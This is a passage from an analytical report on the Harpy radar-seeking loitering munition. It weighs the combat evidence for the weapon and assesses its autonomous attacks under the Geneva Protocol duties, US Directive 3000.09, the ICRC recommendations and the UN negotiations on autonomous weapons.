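The company and the ICRC may both be right. IAI can read its customers' reports, which may describe attacks that no government has acknowledged. It may also use "combat" to include missions in which radar crews switched their radars off and the Harpy found nothing to attack, which an air force would count as successful suppression. IAI could also be counting the Harop's record as experience for the whole family.

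Investigators would need to establish which weapon was used and how it chose its target. The wreck of a standard Harpy beside a destroyed radar would be strong evidence that the weapon found the radar itself, because no operator could have selected it on video. The same wreck would prove little if it were a Mini Harpy, which can either home in on radar signals or attack a target an operator selects on video. Investigators would then need its mission settings, a recording of the control link or testimony from someone who took part.

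The table lists a grade for each main claim. "Independently confirmed" means that people outside the armed forces and companies involved have supported the claim with records, footage or wreckage.

| Claim | Control mode | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Rainbow missed in more than half of 16 test flights | Autonomous | Independently confirmed, by congressional auditors |
| Tacit Rainbow hit a radar that had switched off once | Autonomous | Claimed by one side, the US Air Force |
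| Azerbaijan used the Harop in 2016 | Operator-approved, as far as is known | Independently confirmed, from video |
| A Harop killed seven volunteers on a bus in 2016 | Operator-approved, as far as is known | Claimed by one side, Armenia |
| Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions in 2020 | Mostly or entirely operator-approved | Independently confirmed, and accepted by both sides |
| The Harop destroyed particular S-300 vehicles in 2020 | Operator-approved, as far as is known | Loss of vehicles confirmed; choice of weapon often uncertain |
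| India used the Harop in 2025 | Operator-approved, as far as is known | Independently confirmed, from wreckage |
| Pakistan brought down 77 drones | Not known | Claimed by one side, Pakistan |
| India used the Harpy at Lahore | Autonomous, if true | Unnamed sources in the press |
| The Harpy has succeeded in combat | Not stated | Manufacturer's statement |

Every independently confirmed combat case in the table involves camera-guided weapons. The confirmed evidence about an autonomous radar-seeking weapon comes from tests of a missile that the United States cancelled in 1990.

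### How much a lack of reported errors proves

No public report describes a Harpy attacking a civil or friendly radar. This offers little reassurance, because it seems that the weapon has made few attacks and that not all of them were investigated.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Harpys have made 50 attacks, and that a good seeker picks the wrong emitter in 1% of attacks and a bad one in 10%. If the attacks are independent and the public learns of a fraction r of all errors, the chance that it hears of none is (1 − er)⁵⁰, where e is the error rate.

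| Share of errors that become public | Chance of no reports with the good seeker | Chance of no reports with the bad seeker |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 95% | 61% |

If every error became public, 50 attacks with no reported errors would be over 100 times as likely with the good seeker as with the bad one, which would be strong evidence that the seeker was good. If only one error in ten became public, that record would be just 1.6 times as likely with the good seeker. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable would then be only about 61% sure that the seeker was good, and would learn almost nothing from five attacks with no reported errors.

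One in ten may even be too high, because the attacker often learns nothing about the result. The country that was hit may keep the loss of a radar secret, or may find fragments that don't show what the planners intended. If a civil radar was hit, its owner might well assume the attack was deliberate. Most of the HARM's known errors were discovered because they affected American forces.

Customers have also kept the number of attacks secret. That number matters because ten errors in 20 attacks would lead to a very different conclusion than ten in 10,000. Even a thousand flawless Harop strikes would not reduce the uncertainty about the error rate of the Harpy's emitter library.

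A customer could learn more on a test range than from years of combat. Testers would set up civil radars and friendly military ones beside copies of enemy sets, and record every match. If no wrong match occurred in 149 independent trials, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate under those conditions was below 2%. A crewed aircraft could carry a Harpy's seeker over the range repeatedly, so the trials wouldn't use up 149 weapons. The Air Force tested Tacit Rainbow's seeker aboard a crewed aircraft in the 1980s, according to GAO.

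## Whether the three limits satisfy law and policy

Whether a particular Harpy launch is lawful depends partly on how often the seeker picks the wrong radar, who lives near the right one, and what can change during the flight. A range test could show how often the seeker errs, but not the other two. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war cover them.

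### What a commander has to judge

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States haven't ratified it, but both broadly accept its central duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as customary law.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Under the Protocol, an object can be a military objective by its "nature, location, purpose or use". A missile battery's fire-control radar is military by nature. An airport radar is normally civilian but becomes a military objective by use if an air force directs fighters with it. Planners can list the fire-control radar in an emitter library because its signal reveals its type. But the airport radar's signal is the same whether or not an air force is using it, so planners can't write an entry that covers it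 only during military use.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the test uses expected harm and anticipated advantage, lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or should have found out. The number of civilians actually killed doesn't by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

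Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

| Duty | What the commander can judge before launch | What depends on facts hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether every library entry describes a military radar, and which similar emitters are in the area | Whether a ship or another newcomer has brought a matching civil radar into the area |
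| Proportionality | Where people live, what the warhead would do to a building, and what destroying a radar is worth | Who is beside the radar during the dive, and whether destroying it still matters |
| Precaution | Whether the intelligence is recent, and whether a smaller area, a shorter search or another weapon would do | Whether anyone learns of a change in time and can stop the attack |

The military advantage of an attack can change as much as the danger. Destroying a radar that covers the route of an air raid brings a large advantage until the last aircraft is on its way home and perhaps very little afterwards, but a Harpy with three hours of fuel left would still attack the radar.

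### A radar that moves beside an apartment block

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy at noon. A photograph taken an hour earlier shows a missile-guidance radar of a listed type in a field outside a town. At two o'clock the radar's crew drives it into the town and parks it beside an apartment block. At four o'clock the crew transmits, the Harpy's seeker matches the signal to the listed type, and the weapon dives at the radar.

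The attack satisfies the duty of distinction, because the radar is still a military objective after moving from the field to the town. The crew may well have broken the law, since the Protocol requires armed forces to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives near densely populated areas. But that doesn't release the attacker from its duties towards the residents.

Proportionality depends on what the commander should have expected at noon. The radar was mobile, so nobody could assume it would stay in the field. Suppose the planners estimated a one in ten chance that it would be beside homes during the attack, and expected a strike there to kill five residents on average (both figures are invented). The expected toll at noon was 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 deaths. By four o'clock, with the radar beside homes, it was five. A commander might reasonably judge that destroying the radar justified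 an expected 0.5 deaths but not five. An operator with a camera could break off the one attack in ten that endangers residents and carry out the rest, which would avoid most of the expected deaths.

The duty to take precautions also applies to the commander's choice of a weapon that nobody could recall. Sending a Harop would have been a feasible way to protect the residents if one was available and its link was likely to work, but it might not have been feasible if enemy jammers covered the area. The planners could also have kept the search far enough from the town that the seeker couldn't detect a radar there. An end time of three o'clock would also have spared the apartment block, but the weapon wouldn't have hit the radar.

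Suppose a surveillance drone photographs the radar beside the apartment block at half past three. The commander knows that the attack must stop but cannot stop it, and may only be able to warn the residents. Whether the commander has broken the law depends on whether it was lawful at noon to launch a weapon that couldn't be recalled, when it was foreseeable that the radar might be moved next to homes.

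### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, comes closer than any other national policy to making two of the Harpy's limits, on where and when it attacks, into a rule. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

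A Harpy that reliably destroys itself at the end of its loiter time would meet the requirement on time. Whether it would meet the requirement on area is harder to judge, because no public source shows that the weapon has a strike boundary or explains what it does when jamming prevents it from determining its position. Without a link, it can't get more input from an operator, so it could comply only by breaking off the attack.

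The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a nine-hour search over 3,000 km² would comply if the commander intended it. The main check on this is a broader rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that neither the original directive nor the 2023 version explains what "appropriate" means.

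The procedure for approving weapons is stricter. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and others that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. None of these exemptions covers the Harpy, so the American version that companies agreed in June 2026 to build would presumably need senior approval before US forces fielded it. So would the Mini Harpy, because the rule covers weapons with both an autonomous and an operator-approved mode. A Harop without an autonomous mode would be exempt.

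An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its target set take it outside the original approval. Adding another fire-control radar to a Harpy's library probably wouldn't require one. Adding ships' navigation radars might, since merchant vessels could then match the library, but the directive sets no threshold for how large a change has to be.

The United States may soon replace these rules, which it last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that no new version had appeared by the end of that month, and none appears to have been published since.

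The directive binds only the US Department of Defense, so IAI and its other customers don't have to follow it. No comparable Israeli rule for the Harpy is public.

### The Red Cross recommendations

The ICRC has done more than any government to spell out what limits on area, time and target class should achieve, starting with a joint study with SIPRI. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people interact with it. The Harpy's limits are all controls on the weapon. Keeping civilians out of the area would be a control on the surroundings, and a link that let someone supervise the weapon and intervene would be a control on interaction. The study treats these as measures to combine, so limits on the weapon alone would often not be enough.

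In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It recommended regulating the rest through a combination of limits. The first restricts the types of target, for instance to "objects that are military objectives by nature". Others restrict "the duration, geographical scope and scale of use" and the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians. The last provides for human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation".

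The ICRC would therefore accept some autonomous attacks on military radars. A Harpy that attacks only fire-control radars, for two hours, over a stretch of desert that planners have just checked, would satisfy most of its conditions. But a standard Harpy has no communications link, so nobody could intervene. Very tight limits on area and time could arguably make up for this, because the ICRC asks for a combination of limits. Even so, its recommendation on intervention is clear enough that a standard Harpy doesn't meet all of its conditions.

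### The United Nations drafts

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the group of government experts that drafts the text agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target such a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

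The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft as of 18 December, goes into more detail. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person sets the parameters of the target. On this wording, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon even though planners write its emitter library.

The draft prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should ensure that commanders can anticipate and control these effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The weapon also shouldn't be able to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The Harpy would comply with this last requirement, because nothing public suggests that it learns or rewrites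 its library in flight.

The next table compares the Harpy with the directive, the ICRC's recommendations and the December draft.

| Requirement | Where it appears | How the Harpy fares |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict attacks to military objects | ICRC and UN draft | Complies if planners list only radars with no civil counterpart |
| Limit the duration | All three | Complies; fuel sets the outer limit |
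| Limit the area | All three | Uncertain, because no public source shows a strike boundary |
| Limit the number of attacks | ICRC ("scale") and UN draft | One per weapon, but up to 54 from a battery |
| Allow a person to intervene during the attack | ICRC | The standard version apparently doesn't |
| Allow deactivation "and/or" include self-destruction | UN draft | Complies if self-destruction works |
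| End the engagement or consult an operator if the limits can't be kept | Directive 3000.09 | Unknown |

Because the draft says "and/or", a weapon that nobody can switch off would still comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its mission. Self-destruction would prevent a stray Harpy from searching indefinitely, but it wouldn't help the residents of the apartment block.

The draft also calls for effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. This would be difficult with a Harpy that sends no data back, because the attacker would have its launch settings but no record of which emitter the seeker matched or who was nearby.

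The text changed between the December draft and the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states supported it. RTVI relays the Washington Post's account of the last day, which is based on three people familiar with the closed talks. It says that in about 15 hours, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of the same Washington Post report, lists the same removals.

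Austria's delegate partly confirmed this a week later. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate complained about the deletion of important paragraphs and about "partly fundamental changes" that a few unnamed delegations introduced at the last minute.

The December draft contained neither the check on targets nor the demand for predictable and reliable weapons, so negotiators must have added both during 2026. The check would have mattered most for the Harpy, because it would have ruled out the autonomous mode if it had become binding and had covered a seeker's matches as well as targets chosen by AI. The group's chair told the same meeting that the final text still requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's expected effects. None of these accounts mentions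 whether the limits on area, duration and types of target survived.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

The convention's members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, urged them to start a year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

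The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

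The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. The conference leaves the Harpy's legal position unchanged for now, so existing law and national policy still govern its use. The new process may produce only voluntary guidance.

### Do preset limits amount to human control?

In his CEPA article, Borsari argues that the three limits largely satisfy law and policy. He considers the Harpy predictable because it can't learn and can't change the area or frequencies a person has set. He adds that taking people out of the decision may not be a problem in itself if the weapon relies on the same information and rules an operator would have had, and can't override them. He quotes the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who holds that any moral difference depends on what works better in practice, not on how far the operator is from the final decision.

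This argument is strong when the alternative is a pilot with a HARM, who also attacks based on a signal and often can't see the ground around the radar. Planners with time to choose a narrow library could well make fewer mistakes than a pilot with seconds to decide, though the pilot at least knows roughly where the target is.

Borsari's condition fails when the alternative is a Harop, because the Harop's operator would have seen the apartment block and the Harpy's seeker can't detect it. The two weapons work from different information, so Davidovic's test depends on how much harm each causes in practice. Nobody can compare that harm from the public record, which contains no confirmed combat use of the Harpy's autonomous mode.

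Bode and Watts want limits on area and duration too, but they don't think such limits are enough. In a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, they argue that as loitering munitions cover wider areas for longer, people make their deliberate judgements further in space and time from the use of force. When someone launches the weapon, its exact target is still unclear. A shorter search reduces this distance but doesn't remove it, because the person has still judged only a region and a kind of target, not the place where the warhead lands.

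They also worry about precedent. Diplomats discussing weapons already in service often treat current practice as "best practice". If states accept the Harpy because its target class is narrow, makers can present later weapons with much wider classes as a continuation of accepted practice. There is some support for this concern, since IAI now advertises the Mini Harpy as capable of "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types", though the company may still mean that a person approves each attack.

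Much of their evidence concerns weapons unlike the Harpy. Of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue, 14 can attack people and makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. A seeker that responds only to missile-guidance radars doesn't have to tell a fighter from a civilian, which is the hardest problem these weapons raise. But an attack on a radar can still harm civilians nearby, and their argument about that risk applies fully to the Harpy.

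They accept that most makers describe their weapons as needing a person's approval for each strike, but doubt that approval always means much. Operators under stress may trust the software too readily, or know too little about the situation to question it. So adding a camera and an approval button to the Harpy would answer their objection only if the person pressing the button could judge the target.

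### What Israel, the United States and China say

Israel opposes new binding rules. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the November conference, lists it with the United States and Russia among the large arms producers that resisted a demand by about 100 countries for such rules. In earlier rounds of the talks, Israeli diplomats argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm by attacking more precisely. The claim about civilian harm is plausible if a munition with a narrow radar library is compared with a bombing raid on an air-defence site. It is harder to defend if the munition is compared with the Harop, which the same company makes.

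The United States holds that the law binds people and not machines. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* explains that a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements as long as the people who use it can comply with the law. The December draft says much the same about machines, so few governments seem to dispute this. Governments disagree about what a weapon's users must know. The United States rejects a single required level of control and prefers "appropriate" human judgement, which can vary with the weapon and the situation. A general who sends a Harpy over an empty sea needs less information than one who sends it over a suburb, and a fixed rule might require the same of both.

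American policy may be moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine's statement, which is about the future.

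China supports further work on rules under the convention, as its delegate said in September 2026, but it defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper it listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. The Harpy appears to have the first three. With a well-chosen library it isn't indiscriminate, and it doesn't learn, so a ban that required all five features wouldn't cover it.

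The same paper describes "acceptable" weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. A Harpy without a link doesn't meet that description either, so it fits neither category. China bought Harpys in the 1990s and has shown a similar weapon of its own, so it has a practical reason not to want a ban that covers them.

Russia goes furthest in leaving the matter to governments. Its delegate told the September meeting that control over these weapons is important, but that each state should choose the form and method of that control.

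### Each target or the attack as a whole

These positions rest on different views of what a commander has to judge. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but doesn't specify whether a Harpy's attack begins at launch or only when the weapon dives, perhaps eight hours later. If it begins at launch, one judgement can cover the whole mission, whereas somebody has to judge each target if each dive is a separate attack.

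People who favour one judgement can point to older weapons. A gunner can't recall a shell, and lawyers assess the decision on the information available when the gun fired. A navy that lays a sea mine doesn't know which ship will set it off, yet the law permits such mines under certain conditions. When Britain, Germany and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole. But these declarations concern the advantage, and don't clearly allow a commander to average the danger to civilians over places that nobody has looked at.

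The argument that an attacker must judge each target rests on the wording of the duties. An attacker must verify "the objectives to be attacked", which is difficult when no one yet knows what they are. The Protocol bans attacks that aren't directed at "a specific military objective", and it forbids treating clearly separate objectives in a town as a single target. The duty to cancel would have little effect if an attacker could avoid it by choosing a weapon that sends back no information and can't be stopped. On this view, sea mines are a poor precedent because states wrote special rules for them to deal with this danger.

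Both readings cause problems when taken to extremes. Without some upper limit, a month-long search over half a country could count as one attack that a commander had judged in advance. A strict requirement to judge each target would rule out sea mines, and perhaps some missiles that find their target only after launch. The ICRC's wording suggests a middle position. The organization wants limits on duration, area and scale partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". On this view, a limit is tight enough when the commander can foresee what the weapon will hit and who will be near it, so a nine-hour limit is not automatically sufficient.

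The table applies both readings to four missions. Its conclusions are arguments rather than settled law, since no court appears to have ruled on such a weapon.

| Mission | One judgement for the whole attack | A judgement of each target |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, one known battery in a desert, two hours | Probably lawful if planners have just checked the area | Probably lawful, because the commander has judged this target and its surroundings |
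| Harpy, open sea, fire-control radars found only on enemy warships, nine hours | Probably lawful if planners can rule out neutral warships with the same radars | Doubtful, because nobody has judged the particular ship |
| Harpy, region with towns, radar positions unknown, nine hours | Hard to justify | Unlawful |
| Mini Harpy in operator-approved mode, same region | Lawful if the operator can see enough to judge | The same |

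Neither reading makes the Harpy unlawful everywhere. The existing ban on indiscriminate weapons covers weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A commander can follow both rules with a Harpy, as in the desert mission, so the argument is about whether particular launches are lawful.

The readings differ most over the missions for which IAI sells the weapon, which are attacks "without prior intelligence on the target's location". If one judgement can cover a whole mission, a commander may launch such an attack wherever the area has few enough civilians and other matching emitters. If somebody must judge each target, the commander needs to know before launch which radar the weapon will find and what is around it. A commander who knows that could often fire an ordinary missile instead.
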